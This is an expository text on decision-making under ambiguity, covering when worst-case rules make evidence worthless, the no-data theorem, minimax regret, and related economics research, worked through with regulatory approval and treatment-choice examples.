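A naive decision-maker makes the best plan for the current worst case and expects to stick to it. With priors from 0.6 to 0.8, they first plan to stop at time 2.60. From time 0.50 they keep postponing, planning each time to search for another 2.10 units of time, and from 1.48 they settle on stopping at 3.58. Auster and colleagues find that naive people search too long but never stop early to restrain themselves. With priors from 0.3 to 0.8, naive behaviour guarantees 0.712, compared with 0.731 for someone with foresight. Auster and colleagues leave open the case of someone who considers their future behaviour only occasionally.

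Random stopping works as a hedge only if the decision-maker thinks the worst belief cannot depend on how the randomisation turns out. A more pessimistic person, who judges each outcome of the randomisation by its own worst belief, gains nothing from it. Auster and colleagues show that such a person may still stop early if ambiguity is large enough, but only at a single belief, and searches at the beliefs on either side. In the numerical example, this would require priors ranging from below 0.001 to above 0.999. With priors from 0.3 to 0.8, the more pessimistic person searches until 3.58. Early stopping is therefore a much less robust prediction than prolonged searching.

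A changing worst case can lead people to act earlier or later than they planned. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing decisions under model uncertainty*, study someone who must act before an uncertain time limit. If only the remaining time is ambiguous, this person acts as soon as any model they consider makes acting optimal, even if they had planned to wait longer. If the payoff from acting is also ambiguous, they often wait longer than they first planned. Auster and Kellner also find that small changes in the set of models can greatly alter what a person wants to do at a given moment, but the best consistent plan is robust to such changes. This is a reason to rely more on predictions about people with foresight than on those about naive people.

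Similar conflicts arise for people who are less pessimistic. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, study a rule that gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst, for someone who watches a randomly moving quantity whose drift and volatility are both ambiguous. The rule again makes plans inconsistent over time, so they also look for an equilibrium, a policy that no later self wants to abandon. They prove that repeatedly revising any initial stopping policy leads to such an equilibrium.

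## When does worst-case reasoning make evidence worthless?

Some of the refusals of evidence described so far depend on a lack of commitment. Epstein and Ji's cutoff, for instance, disappears for a person who keeps the original priors and can fix a sampling plan in advance. But evidence can also be worthless to someone who can commit to any plan, and in extreme cases even proof is worthless. Whether this happens depends on how far the ambiguity is bounded, and "bounded" can mean at least three things:

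- Every prior stays away from certainty. In the approval example, no prior gives the product less than a 0.3 chance of being good.
- Every experiment that the decision-maker considers possible carries some minimum of information, so none of them is as useless as a coin toss.
- The range of states leaves out any state in which the default action is already best.

Here, bounded ambiguity means the limits on priors and on experiments together. The limit on states is a much stronger assumption. A regulator who was sure that refusal was never the best choice would approve without testing.

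### The condition for a test to have value

Suppose approving a good product gains G, approving a bad one loses K, and refusing yields 0. A test passes good products with probability a and bad ones with a lower probability b. Let p be the lowest probability of "good" in the set, and suppose p is low enough that the decision-maker would refuse if there were no evidence.

Under a prior that gives "good" a probability of π, approving only after a pass has an expected payoff of πaG − (1 − π)bK. This rises with π, so the worst prior is p, and the plan beats refusal exactly when

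paG > (1 − p)bK

No other plan can make a test worthwhile if it doesn't meet this condition. Approving after a fail loses at p, because a fail makes a good product less likely than it was before the test.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)bG gives

p/(1 − p) × a/b > K/G

The left side is the odds, under the lowest prior, that a product is good once it has passed. These odds must be higher than the number of good approvals needed to offset one bad one.

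In the approval example, G and K are both 1 and the 80 per cent test has a/b = 4, so p must be above 0.2, the threshold found earlier. If the product passes two independent 80 per cent tests, the ratio rises to 16, and the floor only has to be above 1/17, or about 0.06. More testing can therefore make up for a lower floor.

### An example with 88 tests

The amount of testing can be large when the stakes are high. Suppose p = 0.01 and approving a bad product loses 100 times as much as approving a good one gains. Good products always pass, bad ones pass 90 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent. If the decision-maker approves only after n passes out of n, then b = 0.9ⁿ and the condition becomes

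0.01 > 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ × 100

so 0.9ⁿ must be below 0.000101. It is 0.000104 after 87 tests and 0.000094 after 88. The first 87 tests are worth nothing even if they are free. With 88, the guarantee is about 0.0007 times G. It can never exceed 0.01 times G, because under the lowest prior only one product in 100 is good.

| Lowest probability that the product is good | Tests needed | Upper limit on the guarantee, in units of G |
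|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 110 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 132 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

About 22 more tests offset each tenfold drop in the floor. But the upper limit on the guarantee also falls tenfold each time, so the whole series of tests is worth much less to the decision-maker.

When p = 0, the left side of the condition is 0, so no test can satisfy it, and even a perfect test (a = 1, b = 0) is worth nothing.

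The same is true well beyond this example. Suppose the default action yields d in every state, and some prior in the set assigns probability 1 to states where no other action yields more than d. Under that prior, any plan based on any experiment has an expected payoff of at most d. The plan's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff across the priors in the set, so it is also at most d. The default action guarantees d without evidence, so no experiment has any value.

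If the set contains no such prior, some experiment does have value to a person who would otherwise choose the default. Consider one that reveals the state perfectly. Choosing the best action in each state never pays less than d, and every prior gives some probability to a state in which it pays more. (This assumes a finite number of states and a closed set of priors.)

### The no-data theorem

Critics noticed the problem soon after Wald proposed his rule. Manski traces the objection to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic". He complained that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would stop a person who followed it from acting as if completely ignorant. Savage did not work out the claim, but Manski proved it in 2004 for a planner who has data from a trial of a new treatment and already knows how well the existing one works.

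Savage's 1954 book gives an example in which a decision-maker who judges by the worst case ignores even extensive information. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, agrees that in some cases no experiment has any value under this rule, whereas someone who follows minimax regret would always pay for some conceivable experiment.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) give a more general result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Their policy maker chooses what share of a population will get a new policy, and the payoff is linear in that share. The data are normally distributed estimates with a known variance, and their means depend on the state in a known way. Different states can produce the same means, so even unlimited data may not reveal whether the new policy is better. Econometricians call this partial identification.

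Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that keeping the status quo whatever the data show is a maximin rule under two conditions:

- In at least one state, the new policy is no better than the status quo.
- The status quo's lowest payoff over all states equals its lowest payoff over the states in which the new policy is no better.

The second condition holds automatically if the payoff of the status quo is known. The result follows because no rule can do better than the status quo in a state where the new policy is no better. The worst case of any rule is therefore at most the status quo's lowest payoff over those states. Under the second condition, never adopting the policy guarantees exactly this payoff. The argument doesn't rely on the normal distribution or partial identification, so it also holds when enough data would reveal the truth.

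In the main example, a government is considering a policy that other countries have tried. It assumes that the effects in two countries differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference in their characteristics. In an illustration based on an earlier empirical study, the chosen values imply that the effect in the most similar country is within 18.75 of the effect at home, and the estimate for that country has a standard error of 3.9. If this estimate were 50, the effect at home would almost certainly be above 20. Even then, a government that never adopts the policy would be following a maximin rule.

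The theorem leaves open whether other rules do equally well. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains why they usually do worse if the status quo's payoff is known. Suppose a rule adopts the new policy after some results and keeps the status quo after others. In a state where the policy is harmful, sampling error gives the rule some chance of adopting it, so the rule's worst-case payoff is below the status quo's.

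Another theorem of Montiel Olea and colleagues shows that no rule in their model is dominated when partial identification is more than a borderline possibility. Any rule that does better than the no-data rule in some states must therefore do worse in others, even though the no-data rule ignores good data. An argument against the no-data rule has to show that it gives up a lot in some states and gains little in others.

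### A class of products

We can measure both with a variant of the approval example. A regulator must now approve or refuse a class of products as a whole. It knows only that the share of good products lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and it can run the 80 per cent test on 1,000 of them. Each possible share is a state, and the set of priors contains every distribution over these states. Refusal is best if the share is below one half, so the theorem applies and the regulator refuses however many products pass. The same test was worth 0.1 per product when the regulator could decide on each product separately.

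The floor of 0.3 means that every prior gives each product at least a 0.3 probability of being good. A prior can meet this floor and still give probability 1 to the class as a whole being bad. The survey would have value only if every prior gave some probability to shares above one half.

A regulator could approve the class if more than 55 per cent of the tested products pass. The worst case for this rule is a share just below one half, where the expected loss is about 0.000004 per product. If the share is 0.8, the rule almost always approves and gains 0.6 per product. The maximin criterion still rejects the rule because −0.000004 is less than 0. It is hard to imagine a regulator wanting to give up a possible gain of 0.6 per product to avoid such a small expected loss.

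Rosenthal's regulator avoids this problem by discarding the shares that the data contradict before looking for the worst case. Bayes' rule can't discard them here, because a prior that assigns probability 1 to a share of 0.4 still does so after any result.

Manski describes a similar procedure for finite samples, in which a planner uses the data to estimate a set of states and then acts as if that set were correct. If 56 per cent of 1,000 products pass, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of good products runs from about 0.55 to 0.65. Even in the worst case within that interval, approval yields a gain of 0.1, so the regulator approves. Manski insists that a planner should still judge such a procedure by how it performs in all the states considered possible. By Wald's criterion, the procedure is slightly worse than always refusing.

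*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) applies the worst case only to what cannot be learned from the data. The decision-maker averages over the likely values of everything else, so a prior is needed only for quantities that can be estimated from the data. In the government example, the government averages over the likely effects in the other country and assumes the worst about how the effect at home differs. If it uses only the most similar country and starts with a flat prior for the effect there, it adopts the policy when the estimate is above 18.75.

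Another solution is to judge a rule by a low quantile of its payoff instead of the average. In the class example, the 55 per cent rule wrongly approves a bad class less than once in 1,000 surveys. If the regulator judges this rule by the payoff it achieves at least 99 per cent of the time, its worst case is the same as that of refusing. As *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* notes, rules that use data can then be optimal if their error probabilities are small enough. However, always refusing remains equally good, so the criterion allows the regulator to use the data but does not require it.

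### When the default action is not safe

The theorem's second condition fails if refusal does most harm when the product is good, as with a vaccine in an epidemic. Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the set contains every prior from 0 to 1. Without evidence, the best guaranteed expected payoff is ½, from tossing a coin. Following the 80 per cent test guarantees 0.8, because it leads to the right decision 80 per cent of the time in either state. The test is therefore worth 0.3, even though the set excludes no prior. For the same reason, Auster and colleagues' decision-maker kept searching under complete ambiguity when searching reduced the payoff only slightly.

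If both options could turn out as badly as possible, the maxmin criterion gives no guidance. Suppose two treatments each have an unknown cure rate between 0 and 1. In the state where neither cures anyone, every rule yields a cure rate of 0, so every rule has the same worst case. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, say that this often happens and give it as a reason why researchers have turned to minimax regret.

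### Tests of unknown quality

So far the decision-maker has known how reliable each test is. If they don't know, and a test might be uninformative, then judging by the worst case means treating it as uninformative. The signal is then unrelated to the state, so any plan amounts to choosing an action at random, and its guarantee is no higher than the best guarantee available without evidence.

In the original approval example, suppose the test is right with a probability q between 0.5 and 0.9, for good and bad products alike. As before, approving only after a pass guarantees q − 0.7, which falls to −0.2 in the worst case, q = 0.5. The test is therefore worthless to a maxmin decision-maker, even though it might be right 90 per cent of the time. Repeating it doesn't help, because every repetition could be no more informative than a coin toss.

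If q is at least 0.6, a single test is still worthless, and so are two. But approving only after three passes in three independent tests guarantees 0.3 × 0.216 − 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.02. Enough independent tests will always have some value if every test carries a minimum amount of information and the priors have a positive lower bound.

Under prior-by-prior updating, a long series of results may not raise the payoff that approval guarantees, even if the results seem to show that the test is informative. Suppose q could again be as low as 0.5 but is the same in every test, and one product passes 90 tests out of 100. Coin tosses would produce such a result less than once in a quadrillion attempts. But if one of the priors assigns probability 0.3 to "good" and probability 1 to the test being a coin toss, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of "good" at 0.3, so approval still guarantees only −0.4.

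### Discarding theories that fit badly

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, offer a way to deal with such priors. In their model, a theory combines a prior over what the person is trying to learn with an account of how each observation arose. The person keeps a theory only if the likelihood of the data under it is at least a fraction α of the highest likelihood under any theory, then updates the remaining theories by Bayes' rule. The person keeps only the best-fitting theories when α = 1, and nearly all of them when α is very small. The person repeats the comparison after each observation using the whole history, so a discarded theory can return.

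After 90 passes in 100 tests, the theory that the test is a coin toss is over a quadrillion times less likely than the best-fitting theory. With any reasonable α, the decision-maker rules out the coin-toss theory and approves.

Discarding theories does not always remove the ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider show this with urns that each contain five balls, which can be black or white. A coin toss decides the colour of one ball, called the coin ball. The person knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour, so the chance of drawing black is initially between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first version, the person draws repeatedly from the same urn and puts the ball back each time. The ambiguity gradually disappears, and the person ends up treating the share of black draws as the true share of black balls in the urn.

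In the second version, the coin ball stays the same, but before each draw a new administrator who knows nothing about the earlier urns replaces the other four. The person can hope to learn the colour of the coin ball but learns nothing about the next four balls. If the coin ball is black, the chance that the next ball drawn is black is always between 0.4 and 0.8. A person who judges by the worst case will therefore always prefer an urn known to hold two black and two white balls besides the coin ball.

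Without the step that discards theories, more data can widen the range of probabilities in the second version. Suppose 60 per cent of the balls drawn are black. After 5 draws, the probability that the coin ball is black lies between 0.37 and 0.82. After 50 draws, it lies between 0.005 and almost 1. The range widens because a share of 60 per cent would point strongly to a white coin ball if every urn had three other black balls, but to a black one if every urn had only one other black ball.

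Epstein and Schneider find that with α = 0.1, the interval after 5 draws is about 0.4 to 0.8. With α = 0.001, the interval widens between 5 and 20 draws. They prove that, under certain conditions, beliefs about the coin ball eventually settle on one colour.

However, their test favours theories in which each urn's contents are tailored to the ball drawn from it. After 50 draws with α = 0.001, the person has discarded the theory that every urn had three black balls besides the coin ball, even though such urns would give black exactly 60 per cent of the time if the coin ball were white. Resolving the ambiguity this way relies on a debatable view of which explanations are plausible.

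### What unlimited data can settle

Other work on long-run learning also contrasts fixed and changing urns. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that repeated draws from a single ambiguous urn eventually resolve the ambiguity. In *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (2019), Marinacci and Massari prove that ambiguity fades whenever the evidence comes to support a set of models that all make the same predictions. These models may all be false, so a person can stop perceiving any ambiguity and still be wrong.

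When the quality of the signals is ambiguous, the result depends on the updating rule. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) considers normally distributed signals that have the same mean but unknown and possibly different amounts of noise. Under the paper's average-then-update rule, enough signals reveal the true state. If their mean is also ambiguous, some ambiguity about the state can remain forever.

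Under prior-by-prior updating, ambiguity about the noise can prevent learning by itself. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study a person who wants to estimate a state but does not know how precise the sources are. As information accumulates without limit, updating under each theory of that precision leads to certainty about a single value, but the value differs across theories, and the values fill an interval. The person's worst-case estimate is generally wrong, and a small amount of ambiguity can cause a large error.

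Suppose each signal is the truth plus normally distributed noise, and the person thinks any signal might be twice as precise as another. Under one theory, the high signals are the precise ones and get double weight. Under another, the low signals do. With unlimited data, the estimate under the first theory is 0.28 standard deviations of the noise above the truth, and the estimate under the second is the same distance below. Further signals from the same sources don't bring the two estimates any closer.

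Bayesians with different priors face a related problem. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, show that even slight uncertainty about how signals arise can leave two Bayesians' beliefs far apart after infinitely many observations. Each of them can still act on a single probability, whereas a maxmin decision-maker who keeps both views has to judge each option by the view that gives it the lower expected payoff.

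### Who sets the bound?

Defenders of maxmin expected utility can reply that a decision-maker doesn't have to consider every prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule lets the decision-maker leave out priors that assign probability one to a product being bad or a test being useless, and someone who took those priors seriously would hardly bother to test. On this view, the no-data theorem counts against Wald's rule and against very large sets of priors, but not against the maxmin rule in general.

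The reply is sound, but it requires a judgement that the decision-maker may not feel able to make. A floor of 0.01 is a claim about probability, although a much weaker one than a complete prior. Manski points out that statistical decision theory takes the list of possible states, the welfare function and the decision criterion as given. The planner has to choose all three without guidance from the theory. Epstein and Schneider likewise leave the decision-maker to decide which features of the world are learnable and how readily to discard a theory.

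People may use this freedom to choose the set that gives the answer they want. A company seeking approval has reason to argue for a high floor, and an opponent for a floor of 0. Records of similar products can help settle the argument, though a new type of product has no such records. If the share of good products in past batches has never been below 30 per cent, a floor of 0.3 is easy to defend.

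People who roughly agree on a bound may still worry about its exact value. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that a guarantee can collapse when the true prior lies just outside the assumed set. In one of their examples, a seller knows only the median of what buyers might pay. Charging the median guarantees expected revenue of at least half the median, since at least half of the buyers will accept. If the true median is slightly lower, every buyer might refuse. They address this by adding every prior within some distance of the original set and solving the problem again. The guarantee then changes smoothly as that distance grows.

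The approval example is less fragile. Lowering the floor from 0.3 to 0.29 reduces the guarantee from 0.1 to 0.09. In the high-stakes example, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.009 makes 88 tests worthless, but an 89th test restores their value. When independent tests are cheap, the exact floor matters much less than whether it is above 0.

The decision-maker can also turn the question round and ask how low the floor would have to be for the evidence to make no difference. From the condition for a test to have value, the answer is

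p* = bK/(aG + bK)

In the high-stakes example, p* for 200 tests is about 1 in 14 million. A critic who still wanted to refuse after 200 passes would have to argue that the product's initial chance of being good might have been lower.

But this figure assumes the tests are independent. Suppose one bad product in 1,000 has a defect that none of the tests can detect. Then b cannot fall below 0.001, or p* below 1/11, which is about 0.09. With a floor of 0.01, no number of these tests would be worth anything. A regulator in this position would gain more from finding a different kind of test than from settling the argument about the floor.

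## Do regret and other less pessimistic rules make better use of evidence?

A decision-maker who dislikes the no-data result can leave out the most extreme priors, but must then justify the cutoff. Alternatively, they can keep every prior and use a different rule, such as Savage's minimax regret, which counts any shortfall from the best attainable payoff as a loss. Refusing a good product and approving a bad one both count as losses, so evidence that prevents either mistake can have value.

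### Counting missed opportunities

In the notation used earlier for plans, the regret of a plan f in state s is

R(f, s) = maxₐ u(a, s) − Σₓ E(x | s) u(f(x), s)

Under minimax regret, a decision-maker chooses the plan whose largest regret over all states is smallest. The value of an experiment is the amount by which it lowers the smallest maximum regret they can achieve.

In this version of the approval example, the probability that the product is good can be anything from 0 to 1. Refusing a good product and approving a bad one each have a regret of 1. Without evidence, the decision-maker's best option is to toss a coin, which has an expected regret of 0.5 in either state. Approving only after a pass on the 80 per cent test is wrong 20 per cent of the time in either state, so the maximum regret falls to 0.2. No plan can do better, because even a Bayesian who thinks the two states equally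 likely cannot get expected regret below 0.2. The test is therefore worth 0.3 in reduced maximum regret, while a maxmin decision-maker with the same priors gives it no value.

Manski (2022) notes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that a planner who knows something about the probabilities can instead minimise the largest expected regret over a set of priors. With priors from 0.3 to 0.8, this regret is still 0.5 without the test and 0.2 with it. A prior of 0.5 is a worst case both with and without the test, so any interval that contains it gives the same figures. Two people who disagree about whether the lowest prior should be 0.3 or 0 can therefore agree about what the test is worth.

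If the stakes are unequal, let G be the gain from approving a good product and K the loss from approving a bad one. Someone who approves with probability δ has a regret of (1 − δ)G if the product is good and δK if it is bad. Raising δ lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal:

δ = G/(G + K)

The maximum regret is then GK/(G + K). If the product can go to some users and not others, δ can be the share who get it.

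In the earlier high-stakes example, where K was 100 times G and bad products passed each test 90 per cent of the time, no number of tests had any value to a maxmin decision-maker without a floor. Under minimax regret, every test has some value. If a product passes all n tests, the decision-maker approves it with probability G/(G + 0.9ⁿK). The maximum regret is 0.99G without tests, 0.92G with 20, 0.49G with 44 and 0.01G with 88.

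### Following the results of a trial

Evidence also helps the regulator who tests 1,000 products before approving or refusing a whole class in which the share of good products is between 0.3 and 0.8. If half the class is good, half of the tested products pass on average.

| Rule | Worst expected payoff per product | Maximum regret per product |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0.6 |
| Approve with probability 0.6, without data | −0.24 | 0.24 |
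| Approve if more than 55% pass | −0.000004 | 0.10 |
| Approve if more than 52.6% pass | −0.0004 | 0.044 |
| Approve if more than 50% pass | −0.009 | 0.009 |

Wald's rule chooses the first row and minimax regret the last. The survey lowers the smallest maximum regret from 0.24 to 0.009.

The 50 per cent cutoff can be derived by supposing that an opponent picks the share of good products to make regret as large as possible. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, explain that this opponent faces a trade-off, because a large difference between the two options makes a mistake worse but also easier to avoid with data. Here the opponent does best with a share of about 48 or 52 per cent. The regulator then makes the wrong decision about 23 per cent of the time, and each wrong decision loses 0.04 per product. A Bayesian who thought these two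 shares equally likely would approve exactly when more than half of the products passed.

The empirical success rule is to choose whichever treatment did best in the trial. In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) found that this rule is close to the minimax regret rule in many cases, but not for small samples and some trial designs. He also showed that when each outcome is a success or a failure and the trial compares matched pairs of patients, minimax regret requires choosing the treatment with more successes.

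A trial with one patient shows how far the two rules can differ. Suppose the existing treatment is known to cure 80 per cent of patients, and nothing is known about the new one. The empirical success rule adopts the new treatment if the patient recovers. Its maximum regret is 0.16, which occurs when the new treatment cures 40 per cent. The planner could achieve the same maximum regret without the trial by giving the new treatment to 20 per cent of patients. The minimax regret rule adopts the new treatment with probability 5/9 after a recovery and never after a failure, which lowers the maximum regret to 0.09.

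The cutoff of 52.6 per cent in the table corresponds to a conventional hypothesis test, which allows at most a 5 per cent chance of approving a bad class. Its maximum regret is about five times that of the 50 per cent cutoff. Manski (2026) argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* that maximum regret should replace such tests as the measure of how informative a clinical trial is. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski objects that the theory of testing does not justify this difference or account for how much patients lose from each mistake. A regulator with reason to fear bad approvals more can raise K.

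### Approving a drug by degrees

Regulators often have to decide whether to approve a drug before they know its long-term effects. They rely on short trials and on surrogate outcomes, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes using minimax regret to assign treatments to each new cohort of patients, based on what is known at the time. As long as the evidence doesn't settle which treatment is better, some patients get the new drug and others the old one.

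Suppose early results show that the new drug's effect, compared with the old one's, lies between −0.5 and 0.3. Under the formula, 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of patients get the new drug. If a longer trial rules out any loss greater than 0.1, the share rises to 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. It reaches 100 per cent once the evidence rules out any loss.

The same calculation applies to the government in Montiel Olea and colleagues' example, where the effect of a policy at home is within 18.75 of its effect abroad. If the effect abroad were known to be 10, the effect at home would lie between −8.75 and 28.75, and the government would apply the policy to 77 per cent of the population instead of adopting it only if the effect abroad exceeded 18.75.

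For drugs, Manski suggests allowing limited sales while long-term trials continue, then making a final decision once the evidence is sufficient. In a revised version, Manski argues that this would encourage producing stronger evidence, because stronger evidence would allow wider use, and would reduce the harm from mistaken approvals. However, the rule is applied to each cohort separately. It uses evidence from earlier patients but does not account for what treating today's patients could teach about treating later ones.

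### When nobody knows how good the evidence is

A test that might be a coin toss was worthless to a maxmin decision-maker, however many times the product passed. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) use minimax regret to avoid this result. In their main example, the state is equally likely to be "good" or "bad". A person sees n independent results, each correct with the same unknown probability q between ½ and 1, and then states a probability for "good". Regret is the expected squared difference between this probability and the one an expert who knew q would state.

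The squared difference represents someone who will use the belief in many later decisions with different stakes. For a single decision, regret depends only on which side of a cutoff the belief falls on, so there would be no reason to prefer a moderate belief.

After one pass, an expert would be certain the product is good if q = 1, and would stay at ½ if q = ½. The person chooses ¾, midway between these two beliefs, and the maximum regret is 1/16, or 0.063. With two results, the person chooses 0.79 after two passes and ½ after a pass and a fail, and the maximum regret falls to 0.043.

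As n increases, the worst case becomes a mixture of a useless test and a slightly informative one, whose accuracy is about

q = ½ + 0.80/√n

With 10,000 results, for example, q is 0.508. There would be little to regret if q were much higher, because the person could easily tell the test from a coin toss, or if it were much closer to ½, because even the expert would learn almost nothing. Che and colleagues prove that the maximum regret therefore stays above zero however large the sample.

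This doesn't prevent learning from a real test whose accuracy is fixed above ½. If a product passes 90 tests out of 100, as in the earlier example, the large-sample formula gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that it is bad. If it passes 60 out of 100, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that it is good, while an expert who knew that the test was right 60 per cent of the time would say 0.9997.

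Che and colleagues call the loss from this caution the "price of robustness". The expert's error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn), where D depends on q. The cautious person's error shrinks only at the rate e^(−C√n), where C is about 3.2(2q − 1), so four times as many results only double the exponent. The cautious person can also overreact to small samples. After one pass from a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, their belief is ¾, when the correct belief is 0.6.

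The model requires the person to fix the rule for forming beliefs before seeing any results. Someone who imagined a different worst accuracy after each set of results would have the same maximum regret whatever the sample size. The person also has a single prior about the state, so the model addresses doubt about the evidence but not about the prior.

### Why can more options discourage search?

In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2026) apply minimax regret to a person looking for something valuable. Each of n boxes contains either a prize worth v or nothing, and opening a box costs c, which is less than v. The person treats every probability distribution over the contents as possible. A maxmin decision-maker never opens a box, because in the worst case all the boxes are empty.

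With one box, the possible mistakes are wasting c on an empty box and missing a net gain of v − c. The formula G/(G + K) therefore gives (v − c)/v as the probability of opening the box, which is 0.9 if v = 1 and c = 0.1.

Several boxes add the fear of looking in the wrong place. Auster and Che prove that in a worst case at most one box contains a prize. Extra prizes could only help the searcher, and would not help someone who already knew where the cheapest one was. When all the boxes cost the same, finding a single prize by searching in random order costs (n + 1)c/2 on average. If this is less than v, the person starts searching with probability

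Q(n) = (v − c)/(v + (n − 1)c/2)

and, having started, continues until they find a prize or run out of boxes. If it is more than v, they don't search at all.

| Number of boxes | Chance of starting, any distribution | Chance of starting, independent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 18 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.73 |

With 20 boxes, the person gives up because they have no idea where to look, even though a prize certainly exists in the worst case. Adding boxes would never make search less attractive to a Bayesian, who could ignore the extra ones. In the last column, each box independently has the same unknown chance of containing a prize. The chance of starting to search still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

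Differences between boxes can help a person decide where to begin. When costs differ, the person tends to open the boxes that cost less first, and Auster and Che show that someone may search more even when every box costs more, if the costs differ enough. They suggest that online shops could encourage search with recommendations. Their model fits some experiments in which people bought less when offered many products, though they note that this does not always happen.

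Regret also leads to dynamic inconsistency. With 10 boxes, the best plan is to open all of them if necessary. But after finding the first one empty, the person faces a new problem with nine boxes, in which they would continue with probability only 0.64. Someone who foresees this has less reason to start. If the boxes are independent, the person will carry out the best plan.

### Objections to regret

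The oldest complaint about minimising regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose approving a product gains 1 if it is good and loses 1.5 if it is bad, so without evidence the decision-maker approves it for 40 per cent of users. Now add a rushed launch that would gain 2 or lose 5. Refusing a good product now has a regret of 2 instead of 1, so the decision-maker approves the product in the ordinary way for 80 per cent of users and never uses the rushed launch.

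A defender of regret can reply that it measures missed opportunities, so it should depend on what the opportunities were. This is reasonable when the law fixes the options at approval and refusal. It is less convincing when an interested party can add options, since a company could win wider approval by proposing a reckless alternative.

Minimax regret also often requires randomisation, and a regulator might find it hard to justify deciding by tossing a coin. Manski answers that a rule based on a random sample already makes the decision random to someone who has not seen the data. Deliberate randomisation makes intermediate probabilities available. For drugs, the regulator can treat a share of patients instead of tossing a coin for all of them. If randomisation is impossible, the maximum regret in the approval example is 1 without evidence, so the 80 per cent test is worth 0.8 instead of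 0.3.

The high-stakes example is harder to defend. When K is 100 times G, minimax regret approves an untested product about 1 per cent of the time. Doing so lowers the maximum regret only from 1 to 0.99, and would be unwise if a single bad approval could irreversibly harm everyone.

Another problem is that regret is averaged over samples, which can hide how erratic a rule is. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives the example of a new treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, where success counts as +1, failure as −1 and the existing treatment as 0. The empirical success rule gives the new treatment to everyone, but would give it to nobody if one success had been a failure.

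Manski's analysis of observational data contains a more extreme case. Suppose patients received treatment a or b for unknown reasons, and the planner knows nothing about how they would have fared on the other treatment. A patient counts in favour of b if they took b and recovered, or took a and did not. Manski proved that giving b to a share of patients equal to the share counted in its favour has the same maximum regret as the best allocation for someone with unlimited data of this kind. A single record therefore lowers the maximum regret from ½ to ¼, and a million more would not lower it further.

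The proof works because the expected share is the same for every sample size. But with one record, everyone gets the same treatment based on one patient's outcome. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* therefore judges rules by a nonlinear function of regret. If regret is squared, larger regrets count disproportionately. In the original approval example, someone who ends up with a probability of 0.6 that the product is good would approve it for 60 per cent of users, and the share would change gradually with the evidence.

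Minimax regret doesn't always make use of data, either. Guggenberger and colleagues (revised 2026) consider a planner who cares about a quantile of patients' outcomes, such as the median, instead of the mean. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the trial covers both treatments, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, including rules that ignore the data. If the planner knows that the median under the old treatment is above ½, the only minimax regret rule is never to adopt the new one, whatever the trial shows.

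This is because a tiny change in probabilities can move a median from 1 to 0. Suppose one treatment succeeds 51 per cent of the time and the other never does, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Always using the first gives a median outcome of 1. A rule that mistakenly picks the second 3 per cent of the time succeeds only 49.5 per cent of the time, so its median outcome is 0. Any finite trial leaves some chance of a mistake, and the opponent can choose success rates for which that chance is enough to lower the median to 0.

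Guggenberger and Huang point out that researchers have found exact minimax regret rules for very few problems. They propose a numerical method that approximates these rules through repeated play of the game between the planner and an imagined opponent.

### Compromises between the average and the extremes

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting an option's worst case by α and its best case by 1 − α. With priors from 0.3 to 0.8, approval without evidence is worth −0.4α + 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6 − α, so the decision-maker approves if α is below 0.6. Approving only after a pass on the 80 per cent test is worth 0.6 − 0.5α. The test is therefore worth nothing to a complete optimist (α = 0) and 0.1 to a complete pessimist (α = 1). It is worth most to someone with α = 0.6, who without it would be indifferent between approving and refusing.

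When the priors run from 0 to 1, the test has value only if α is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside this range, the decision-maker is too optimistic or too pessimistic for a test of this quality to matter. But a perfect test has value for any α strictly between 0 and 1. Even a small weight on the best case therefore stops the decision-maker from refusing conclusive evidence, though the rule gives no way to choose the weight.

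Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang, Sergio Montero and Erik Snowberg use a different mixture in their theory of experimenters. As in Ellsberg's rule, an experimenter gives some weight λ to the expected payoff under their own prior and the rest to the worst case, which is equivalent to maxmin with a smaller set of priors. If the experimenter's own probability is p₀ and the original set contains every prior, the effective floor is λp₀. When λ and p₀ are both positive, the floor is too, so strong enough evidence always has value.

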